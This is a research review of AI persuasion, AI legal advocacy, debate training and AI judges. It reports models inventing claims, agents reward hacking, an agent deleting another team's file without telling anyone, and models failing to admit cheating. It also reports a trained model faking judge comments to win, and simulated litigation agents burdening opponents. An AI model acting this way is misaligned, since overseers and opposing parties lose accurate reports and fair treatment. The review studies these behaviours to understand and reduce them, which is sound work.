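In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to move them toward an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. GPT-4o, with web search, then rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

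Hackenburg and colleagues tested a method that closely resembles a program picking the draft most likely to win. They trained a forecaster on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the forecaster chose one. With two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points on the scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The loss of accuracy came from choosing replies only for their predicted effect, since nobody had rewarded false claims or changed the models that wrote the replies.

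The researchers also trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points, but the models did not become significantly more or less persuasive. Imitating persuasive conversations therefore does not have to make a model less truthful. Perhaps those conversations were more careful than what the models would otherwise have written.

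The most effective instruction was to rely on facts and evidence. It moved people's views by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it also lowered the share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. The model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, compared with fewer than ten under the others. A typical conversation would therefore have contained at least nine inaccurate claims, compared with about two at most. Accuracy may have dropped because a model that has to produce 25 facts on a narrow issue can run out of ones it recalls reliably.

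Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were only a byproduct and did not themselves persuade people. When they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across the whole experiment, conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but after controlling for the number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones helped.

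*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) provides at most weak evidence against this. The study let GPT-4o mini invent statistics and tailor its arguments to each person's age, job and personality. It moved people toward its side in 51% of debates, compared with 32% for short essays by human writers. But the study had only 33 participants, and the debates differed from the essays in several ways besides the invented statistics. For example, people could argue back, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation alone was considerably more persuasive than a written message.

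Researchers also disagree about which kinds of training make a model persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model in three stages. The first used conspiracy websites, because the model otherwise refused instructions to be more persuasive. The second used persuasive arguments, and the third used pairs of arguments in which one had changed more minds than the other. The researchers had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Some texts were written by versions of the model, some by GPT-4, and others were neutral controls.

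The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the first, a small effect, and the third added almost nothing. This nearly reverses the earlier result, in which imitation did little and choosing the most likely winner did more. The studies used different data, and Dalmiere and colleagues started from an unusual model, so neither result shows what would happen with legal briefs. Their study measured attitude change and does not show how each stage affected accuracy.

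### Arguing for an assigned answer

Lawyers usually argue for whichever side hired them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz to test persuaders who were also assigned a side. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader had instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose their assigned answer.

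| Quiz takers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| With a person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| With Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| With a person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| With Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at steering quiz takers toward both right and wrong answers. When Claude argued for wrong answers, quiz takers did only slightly better than chance. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment, but it was better at getting people to choose wrong answers.

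The researchers told the persuaders to mislead, so the study didn't test whether training makes a model dishonest. It shows that the same skill can serve either side. Part of that skill may lie in how Claude wrote. It used about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for people, and more words of complete certainty, such as "totally". Messages with more of these words persuaded more people, though Liu and colleagues warn that the words may only accompany something else that makes a message persuasive.

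Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each quiz question, mostly because people became harder to mislead. Quiz takers who stayed very confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who had the same experience with a human persuader hardly changed how often they followed that person's advice.

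A judge who catches a lawyer in a false statement may read that lawyer's next brief with suspicion. But if hundreds of lawyers use the same AI advocate under their own names, the judge may blame the lawyer and never connect the error to the tool.

### Invention, exaggeration and selective emphasis

The watch case is an example of invention, or stating something with no basis in the source. El and Zou found a milder problem in the other trained version of the same pitch, which described the case as made from "high-quality materials". That is closer to exaggeration, which stretches a claim beyond what the evidence supports. Selective emphasis, a normal part of advocacy, means making only true and fairly stated points but spending most of the time on the helpful ones.

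In the storage case, an AI advocate would be inventing if it cited a Missouri decision that does not exist. It would be exaggerating if it wrote that Missouri courts "routinely" enforce such clauses when it had found only two trial court rulings enforcing them. Spending three pages on the contract's clear wording and one sentence on the customer's ruined furniture would be selective emphasis.

A lawyer who knowingly files the invented decision makes a false statement of law and breaks Rule 3.3. The exaggeration is harder to classify, because "routinely" might be a false statement about how often courts have ruled a certain way, or a judge might read it as an advocate's optimism. The lawyer may emphasize the contract as much as the client likes, but must still cite the real Missouri decision.

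The experiments mostly measured invention and exaggeration. A fact-checker who rates claims one at a time would give a perfect score to a conversation with 25 true facts, even if all 25 favored one side and the conversation omitted the most important fact on the other side. Persuasion training might therefore make models much more selective about which facts they present without lowering their measured accuracy.

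The difference also affects how much honesty lowers the client's chance of winning. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that false claims are mostly a byproduct, a developer could remove invented material from briefs and lose very few wins. But leaving out the Missouri decision raised the client's chance of winning if nobody noticed. A developer who cares only about winning might gladly remove invented material but have a reason to leave such omissions alone.

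### How often do current models cheat?

The models in these experiments are much weaker than the ones law firms can buy in late 2026. Recent tests of stronger models mostly concern reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or test measure in a way its designers did not want. For example, a legal agent that had to pass an automatic citation checker might delete every citation the checker rejected but keep the sentences that relied on them.

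Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes tests of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

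These rates differ so much, even between models from the same company, that a capable model clearly does not have to cheat often. A law firm cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another. The tests do not show which model would write the most candid brief, since a model that never tampers with a scoring program might still overstate how well a precedent supports its argument.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. Cheating also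 carried over to a new task with no earlier work to copy, where the rate was 70% among agents that had seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had not.

Law firms keep and reuse their old briefs. If Vaid's results carry over to legal work, an agent that reads a winning brief that omits a precedent may copy the omission and leave out precedents in unrelated cases too. A firm would then have to remove bad briefs from its files as well as correct them.

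A supervising lawyer could ask the agent whether it had cheated, but the answer might not be reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked models this after they had attempted to cheat in its experiments. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since models that did admit an action often described it as allowed. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, cheating rates ranged from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Newer models have since replaced both.

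### From sales pitches to briefs

None of these experiments gave a model a client and a case file, trained it to win, and counted what its briefs misstated or left out. Any conclusion about AI advocates therefore depends on how much a court resembles the audiences in the experiments.

In some ways a court is much harder to fool than the simulated customers were. They could not look up the watch case, but a judge can look up a decision, and the opponent has every reason to. A lawyer signs each filing and may face sanctions for what is in it. El and Zou suggest that real users could reduce the problem by drawing on outside knowledge and penalizing fabricated information. An AI advocate trained on real rulings would sometimes lose because it invented a case, and those losses would train it, to some degree, to stop.

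But the audience used in training shapes the model, and it may be nothing like the court that reads the brief. A developer might use a forecaster or a simulated judge instead of real rulings. If that substitute never looks anything up, the advocate learns under the same conditions as the model that invented the silicone. A lawyer may still catch an invented case before filing, but will have to catch the same kind of error in the next brief because the correction isn't part of the model's training.

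Checks also work better against some kinds of dishonesty than others. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in seconds whether a decision exists, but they have to read the decision to discover that a brief exaggerates what it held. An omission is harder still to find, because the reader has to search for a decision that nobody has mentioned. If a developer trains an advocate against a judge who checks citations but does no research, the training will stop rewarding invented decisions but continue to reward omissions. The advocate could then become more accurate by every measure in these experiments without becoming more candid.

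Settlement letters are closer to sales pitches than briefs are. Judges don't normally read them, and the recipient may be an injured person who has no lawyer and no easy way to check a claim about what similar cases are worth. El and Zou's results with simulated customers are therefore more worrying for an AI advocate that negotiates than for one that writes to a court.

Researchers could test an AI advocate more directly with a file like the storage company's. They could train one copy of a model on the rulings of a simulated judge who reads only the brief, train another on the rulings of a judge who also searches for cases, and leave a third untrained. They would have each copy write several hundred briefs from files containing decisions like the Missouri and Kansas ones, then count how many briefs invented authority, overstated it, or left out the Missouri decision. They would also need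 to ask people who read only the brief what they believed about the law, because a brief that lawfully omits the Kansas decision could pass every other test and still mislead them.

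## Do an opponent and a judge correct one-sided advocacy?

Most of the audiences in those persuasion experiments heard only one side, while a judge in a contested lawsuit hears both. If the storage company's AI advocate leaves out the Missouri decision, the customer's lawyer can cite it. According to a common defense of the adversary system, two partisans before a neutral judge will bring out the truth even if neither is looking for it. That can fail even when both sides have lawyers. In *Tyler*, the state did not cite *McGhee*, which would have helped it, so the judges had to find the case themselves.

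### When each side can hide facts but not fake them

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts studied a decision maker who depends for information on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the decision maker can verify anything they present. Milgrom and Roberts found that a shrewd and well-informed decision maker may not need competition between them.

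Suppose a judge knows that an inspector graded the storage company's roof from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), and thinks each grade equally likely. The company can show the report or keep quiet. If the judge treated silence as an average grade of 3, a company with a 4 or a 5 would show its report. The silent companies would then be those with grades of 1 to 3, which average 2, so a company with a 3 would also show its report. That leaves grades 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a company with a 2 would show its report too. Only a company with the worst grade gains nothing by showing its report, so the judge can read silence as a 1.

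This works only if the judge knows that the report exists and what the company wants. A judge who has never heard of the inspection can't infer anything from the company's silence about it. Omitting a precedent creates a similar problem, because a brief that leaves out the Missouri decision looks just like a brief in a case where no such decision exists.

Milgrom and Roberts found that when the decision maker is less sophisticated or less informed, competition is not generally enough to bring out the facts, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's simple version of this condition, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Lawsuits often meet this condition, since a fact that hurts one side usually helps the other.

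But that party must also know the fact. The customer would show the judge the email about the leaking roof, but she has never seen it. Her lawyer, however, can find the Missouri decision in any legal database. An opponent is therefore a better check on omitted law than on omitted evidence, unless discovery gives both sides the same documents. The assumption that nobody can lie also fits law better than facts, since a judge can look up a cited case but can't look up what a witness remembers.

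### Why paying for wins can be cheap

Somebody also has to find the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked whether a decision maker should hire one neutral investigator or two advocates to do it. In their basic model, the decision maker cannot see how hard anyone works and can base pay only on the final decision.

In an invented example with the same structure, there may be evidence for the customer, evidence for the company, or both. Looking for each kind costs $1,200 and has a 40% chance of success. If evidence turns up for only one side, that side wins. If it turns up for both sides or neither, the judge splits the loss between them.

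A neutral investigator who received the same fee whatever happened could do nothing and report finding nothing. The judge therefore has to offer a bonus for a clear win by either side. If *x* is the chance that a search succeeds, one search produces a clear win with probability *x*, and two searches do so with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The second search therefore adds only

2*x*(1 − *x*) − *x* = *x*(1 − 2*x*).

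With *x* = 0.4, one search gives a 40% chance of the bonus and two give only a 48% chance, because evidence for one side can cancel out evidence for the other. The extra 8 percentage points are worth $1,200 of work only if the bonus is at least $15,000. With a $15,000 bonus, an investigator who does both searches earns $7,200 on average for work that costs $2,400. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, the second would not raise the chance of the bonus, and no bonus of this kind would persuade the investigator to do both.

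Now suppose the judge hires two advocates and pays each only if their side wins. Searching raises each advocate's chance of a bonus from zero to 24%, so a bonus of $5,000 is enough to motivate the search. Each advocate earns $1,200 on average, so the judge pays an average of $2,400 for both searches. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, also allows pay to depend on the information supplied and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

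The example assumes that nobody fakes evidence or hides what they find. An advocate who finds evidence for the other side would want to hide it. The neutral investigator would be tempted too, because reporting evidence for both sides pays nothing, while hiding the evidence for one side earns the bonus. Concealment is a danger whenever pay depends on the result, whether or not the person has a client.

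The argument is also mainly about effort, so it is less persuasive for work that software can do with little human effort. A court could run a program that searches for decisions on both sides, without offering anyone an incentive to do the second search. Finding witnesses and old documents still takes human work, so paying partisans may make more sense for those tasks.

### Experiments with mock trials

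In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began testing the adversary system in the laboratory. In a 1972 experiment with Allan Lind, they led participants to expect that a defendant was guilty, then presented the evidence. The expectation influenced verdicts less when two opposing people presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. This supports Fuller's argument that opposing lawyers keep a judge from labeling a case too early.

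The same researchers (1973) had law students play lawyers who could pay for facts about a case. Students working for a client with weak evidence searched harder than students working for the court, which is broadly consistent with Dewatripont and Tirole's model. But the extra searching gave the weaker side more to say than the stronger side, which made the case look closer than it would have on the full evidence.

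Partisanship can also affect witnesses. Neil Vidmar and Nancy Laird (1983) showed people the same incident and then called them to testify for the plaintiff, the defendant or the court. Neutral listeners found that witnesses for one side gave accounts slanted toward that side.

An experiment by Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues (2000) bears most directly on the storage case. In their mock disputes, one party knew a damaging fact. A judge who led the questioning was more likely than the parties to uncover it when the other party knew nothing about it, but letting the parties lead worked better when the other party had some hint of it. The customer with no hint of the email would be better off if a judge asked the questions, while a customer who had heard an employee mention the leak might do better if a lawyer did.

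These experiments used simple cases, and most participants were not practicing lawyers, so the results cannot show which system makes fewer mistakes in real courts. They do suggest that an opponent is most useful when they have some information to work from.

### Two lawyers who ignore each other

Even two advocates who know everything can leave a judge no better informed. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give an example in which a judge must convict or acquit. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and both lawyers know which ones. The payoffs are as follows:

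| | Convict the guilty | Acquit the guilty | Convict the innocent | Acquit the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prosecutor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defense lawyer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The judge wants correct verdicts. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defense lawyer always prefers an acquittal, but each values a win more when the verdict is correct. Each lawyer chooses a policy in advance for advising the judge. The judge knows both policies and acquits if guilt and innocence are equally likely.

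Suppose each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist. The prosecutor says nothing useful, because a judge who knows only that two-thirds of defendants are guilty will convict them all. The defense lawyer does best by recommending acquittal for every innocent client and half of the guilty ones. Out of 300 defendants, that means 100 innocent people and 100 guilty ones. The judge knows that each of these 200 is as likely to be innocent as guilty, so the judge acquits them all and convicts the other 100.

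The judge has now wrongly acquitted 100 people. Without lawyers, the judge would have convicted everyone, including 100 people wrongly. In both cases the judge's average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if every verdict were correct.

The result changes if the lawyers take each other into account. Against this defense lawyer, the prosecutor could raise convictions from 100 to 200 by telling the judge the truth about everyone, so silence is no longer the best plan. The prosecutor might do even better by misleading the judge in some other way, but the defense lawyer would then have a reason to respond. Collina and colleagues ask what happens at an equilibrium, where neither lawyer can gain by changing plans.

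Either lawyer could always switch to telling the judge everything. At an equilibrium, each must therefore be doing at least as well as if somebody had done so. If *P* and *D* are the average payoffs of the prosecutor and the defense lawyer, then

*P*(equilibrium) ≥ *P*(full disclosure)

*D*(equilibrium) ≥ *D*(full disclosure).

In every column of the table, the judge's payoff is the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so adding the two lines shows that the judge also does at least as well as under full disclosure. Full disclosure makes every verdict correct, which is the best the judge can do, so every verdict at the equilibrium must be correct too.

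The general theorem requires only that the judge's payoff be close to a weighted average of the advocates' payoffs, after adding or subtracting a fixed amount. If the remaining difference is never more than ε, the judge loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly loyal adviser.

Advocates who care only about winning do not meet this condition. If the prosecutor gets 1 point for any conviction and the defense lawyer gets 1 point for any acquittal, neither payoff depends on whether the defendant is guilty, so no weighted average of the two can distinguish a correct verdict from a wrong one. Competition between such advocates might still help the judge, but this theorem does not guarantee it. An AI advocate trained only on wins therefore fits the theorem less well than a lawyer who wants to win but prefers to win for clients who deserve it.

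The model also assumes that both lawyers have the same information, that either could tell the judge all of it, and that the judge draws perfect conclusions from what they say. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions and that such equilibria can be hard to compute. Still, their example is a useful warning about training an AI advocate without an opponent. If a developer rewards the AI for persuading a simulated judge who hears nobody else, the AI is being trained to plan like the lawyers who ignored each other.

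### Can AI models argue their way to the truth?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a similar contest as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In this method, called debate training, two models argue before a judge, and whichever one the judge picks receives the reward. It relies on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

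In their first, very simple test, a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it got random pixels from the digit, and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and one for a wrong digit. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them, which is the assumption Milgrom and Roberts made.

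Results with language were less consistent. Experiments in 2022 found that short debates between people did not significantly help judges answer questions about a text. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it before a judge who had not read the story. AI judges' accuracy was 76% after a debate and 48% without one, while human judges' was 88% and 60%. A Google DeepMind study the same year found mixed results when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

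In these tests, the debaters were equally informed and knew more than the judge. In a lawsuit, one side often knows more than the other.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) asked whether rewarding debaters for winning is worse than rewarding them for helping the judge. They used the same kind of reading test and varied the debaters' written instructions without changing the models. They held tournaments between the instructions, dropping the worst half after each round and having a model write variations on the rest. Some tournaments rewarded instructions that won debates, while others rewarded pairs of instructions that together led the judge to the correct answer.

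Instructions selected for winning did at least as well on new questions, and the gap between their results on old and new questions was up to 13.94% smaller. But in one run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two of 20 rounds. Selecting for wins may help at first but become more dangerous if it continues, though a single run is weak evidence.

### Arguing for a position you do not believe

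In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if a model agrees with the side it argues for. They asked four models 300 questions with no agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 on which every model gave a stable answer and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

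All four models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge gave the same answer to a question in about 85% of debates, no matter who was arguing. If the judge shared many of the debaters' opinions, the debaters would have won more often on those positions without arguing any better. The questions also had no correct answers, so the study cannot show that the truth tends to win.

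Another result points the other way. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the writer believed, it usually rated those that contradicted the writer's own position as clearer and more relevant. A model can apparently write a polished argument for a view it would not otherwise express.

When debaters took turns, the second speaker also had a significant advantage in all but one of the pairings. Courts often let the side with the burden of proof speak last, so an AI judge with this bias could favor that side just because it spoke last.

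### What happened when a critic joined the training

The best evidence that an opponent can improve training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026). They trained a Google Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. In the version without an opponent, the model's reward depended on how many of eight judgments accepted its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticized the solution, and the judge read both the solution and the criticism before deciding. The second copy received whatever share of the reward the first copy lost.

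Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It used an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this kind of impersonation. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

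With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model mostly kept its improvement. The difference in peak accuracy was smaller:

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a criticism | 74.7% |
| Computer checks the answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between an AI judge and an answer checker. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Developers of AI legal advocates would face the same problem, since court cases have no answer key.

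But the critic did not become honest. After enough training, instructions to confirm correct solutions had little effect, because only successful attacks earned a reward. The critic sometimes found real gaps and sometimes quibbled about the wording of a problem. Without a word limit, it wrote long criticisms that won almost every debate because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also made it harder for the critic to explain subtle errors. Courts limit the length of briefs too, and this experiment suggests that, besides saving the judge's time, such limits may keep a side from winning through length alone.

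When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. When the first model could reply, its accuracy rose almost to the level it had reached with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections.

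Debate training therefore helps even when neither side is very candid, but it needs limits and a fairly good judge. It is also easier in mathematics than in law, because a wrong step in a proof is wrong no matter who points it out, while lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether storage contracts deserve different treatment. The two debaters were copies of the same model given the same problem, so neither had the advantage in skill or private information that one side in a lawsuit may have.

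### How much should a judge care who is arguing?

Governments and researchers have considered using language models to assist judges or even decide cases. A judge should be open to changing course in response to an argument, but should not side with the better advocate regardless of the merits. Persuadability measures how far a judge's decision depends on who argued the case, with the merits held fixed. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured it for 20 versions of AI judges.

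The experiment used 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI advocates, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. In each of about 24,000 trials, an AI judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, then chose a winner.

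Because the advocates argued each side at random, a judge who ignored their skill should have let each of them win about half the time. If one advocate won *m*₁ of *n* trials against another and lost *m*₂, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, *p* is |75 − 25| ÷ 200, or 0.25. It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one advocate always wins. Adding 0.5 to *p* gives the stronger advocate's win rate.

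Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. For the pair with the largest difference, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Some of the average comes from chance, because the formula counts any imbalance as positive. With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge who tossed a coin would produce an average win rate of about 54%. All 20 judges had higher averages than that, and the differences were statistically significant.

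A judge who tossed a coin would have a low score, but so would a wise judge who saw through clever writing and decided every case on its merits. Suttle and Lillis used two other tests to tell them apart. They reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. They also had judges decide cases with no arguments, then gave them only an argument for the opposite result. These are the results for four of the judges:

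| AI judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Winner changed when the order changed | Decision changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning | 70% | 27% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano looks like the most independent judge in the first column, but it has the worst result in the second. Its decisions changed with the order of the arguments more often than coin tosses would, and it usually changed its decision after reading a one-sided argument. It apparently could not identify the better of two competing arguments. GPT-5.1 and Claude had similar scores in the first column but were much more consistent, so they were probably making their own assessments. Even so, roughly one in six of their decisions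 in this test depended on the order, which has no legal significance.

An opponent did help with another weakness. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was shown its own earlier decision followed by a user's argument against it, it reversed the decision 55% of the time, compared with 11% when it was shown only the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, and a judge hearing two sides has no single user to agree with.

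It is harder to say whether the stronger advocates deserved to win, because the researchers chose cases on which experts disagreed and so had no correct answers for comparison. Advocates did slightly better when they had a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that legal content mattered. But when two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, they agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, even though the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges were therefore responding partly to something these graduates did not value.

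The kind of argument that won also depended on which model was judging. The side making fewer points won 57% of the time before one version of Gemini 3 Pro, while the side making more points won 59% of the time before a small Qwen model. An AI advocate that knew which model would decide the case could adjust its brief to suit that model without improving its legal argument. Newer models may be better judges. Nobody has run the same test on human judges, who may also give too much weight to who is arguing.

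### Who has an equal opponent?

Across these studies, competition helps most when the advocates are about equally good, both have access to the evidence, and the judge can tell a strong argument from a weak one. Many real disputes don't meet these conditions. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguishes one-shotters, who rarely go to court, from repeat players such as insurers and large landlords, who go constantly.

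A repeat player can draft the contract before there is a dispute, keep useful records and hire lawyers who handle the same kind of case every week. It can also accept losing one case if that helps it in later ones. In the storage case, the customer cares about her furniture, while the company cares about whether courts will enforce the same clause against thousands of other customers. If she has a strong case and a good lawyer, the company can pay her to settle. It can then take a case against a weaker opponent to judgment and try to get a favorable precedent. Even a judge who weighs both sides' arguments perfectly might then never hear the best argument against the clause.

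Galanter called his article a set of speculations. Later studies of American appeals courts found that stronger parties often had only a modest advantage. But those studies could miss much of the advantage, because repeat players can settle cases they expect to lose, and many weaker parties never appeal.

The imbalance is more obvious in ordinary state courts. The National Center for State Courts (2015) examined more than 900,000 civil cases from ten urban counties and found that both sides had lawyers in only about a quarter of them. The side without a lawyer was usually the defendant. In many of these cases, if the one lawyer left out a precedent, a busy judge was the only other person trained to notice.

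AI advocates could make some of these contests more equal. If the customer had no lawyer, a cheap program that found the Missouri decision would help her more than it would help a company that already had a legal department. It could also suggest that she ask for emails about the roof, though it could not make the company search for them properly. If only the company had a good AI advocate, the contest would become less equal.

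Giving both sides the same program would make the advocates more evenly matched, but they would share its mistakes, like the five law firms that relied on one forecast. If the program fails to find a case like *McGhee*, neither side will cite it, and a judge who uses the same program may not find it either.

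## Can an AI advocate obey every rule and still harm the courts?

An AI advocate that leaves out a precedent gains from what the judge does not know. Even if the judge knew everything and every statement filed were true, the advocate could still do harm by making a lawsuit longer or more expensive than the dispute justifies. The lawyer in the earlier example does this by demanding thousands of irrelevant documents in the hope that Ruth will run out of money.

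Under Model Rule 4.4 of the American conduct rules, a lawyer may not use tactics whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden someone. But most document requests have some legitimate purpose. Suppose a program sends the requests that it has learned tend to come before good settlements. Those settlements may have been good because answering the requests was expensive. The supervising lawyer could still truthfully say that every request was for relevant documents.

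### A simulated lawsuit

In *LegalSim*, Badhe (2025) built a simulated court to see whether software would find such tactics. Two programs play the plaintiff and the defendant. At each turn, a program chooses one of 13 moves, such as requesting documents, objecting to a request, filing a motion, asking for sanctions, offering to settle or doing nothing. The programs do not write briefs or present evidence.

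A rule engine, a program that applies coded procedural rules, determines what each move does. A move can add to either side's costs or workload, or temporarily block other moves. If the defendant files for bankruptcy, for instance, the engine blocks motions and discovery for 60 steps, much as a real bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the debtor. The judge is a set of probabilities. A permissive judge has a grant rate of 0.65 and a sanction tendency of 0.25, while a strict judge has a grant rate of 0.35 and a sanction tendency of 0.70.

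Badhe scored how hard each agent pressed its opponent:

exploitation = 0.35 × (opponent's fees ÷ own fees) + 0.25 × (opponent's burden ÷ (1 + own burden)) + 0.25 × (settlement offers × weakness of own case) + 0.15 × (compliance with the rules).

The compliance term falls when the judge sanctions the agent. Badhe flagged any simulated case in which an agent scored 0.6 or more.

The main example of an exploit is a loop in which one agent repeatedly makes moderate document requests, with settlement offers in between. Each request adds to the opponent's fees and workload. The opponent replies with ordinary motions, such as one asking the judge for protection from the requests. No request is large enough to bring sanctions or count as disproportionate.

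The storage company could use this loop against its customer. Suppose she claims $20,000 for her furniture and has a 60% chance of winning, so her claim is worth $12,000 on average. The company asks in turn for her receipts, photographs, insurance records, and messages about the furniture. If she expects to spend $7,000 answering these and later requests, continuing is worth only $5,000 to her, and she is better off accepting an offer of $6,000. This is true even though nobody has told the judge anything false and her chance of winning is still 60%.

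### The agent that won most was not the worst offender

Badhe compared four kinds of agent. The win rates below count a settlement as half a win.

| Agent | How it chose moves | Win rate | Exploitation as plaintiff | Exploitation as defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | Learned by trial and error over 300 simulated cases | 0.74 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Hybrid | Learned which general tactic to use, then asked GPT-4o for a move | 0.57 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
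| Language model | Asked GPT-4o for a move, with no training | 0.43 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| Hand-written strategy | Followed simple fixed rules | 0.25 | 40.0 | 8.3 |

Training rewarded the agent for burdening its opponent, although Badhe presents the loop as something the agents discovered for themselves. The trained agent earned 0.20 points for each unit of burden it added to the other side and lost only 0.01 for each unit added to its own. A win for the plaintiff was worth 5 points, so adding 25 units of burden to the other side earned as much as winning. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an agent rewarded only for winning would learn the same tactics.

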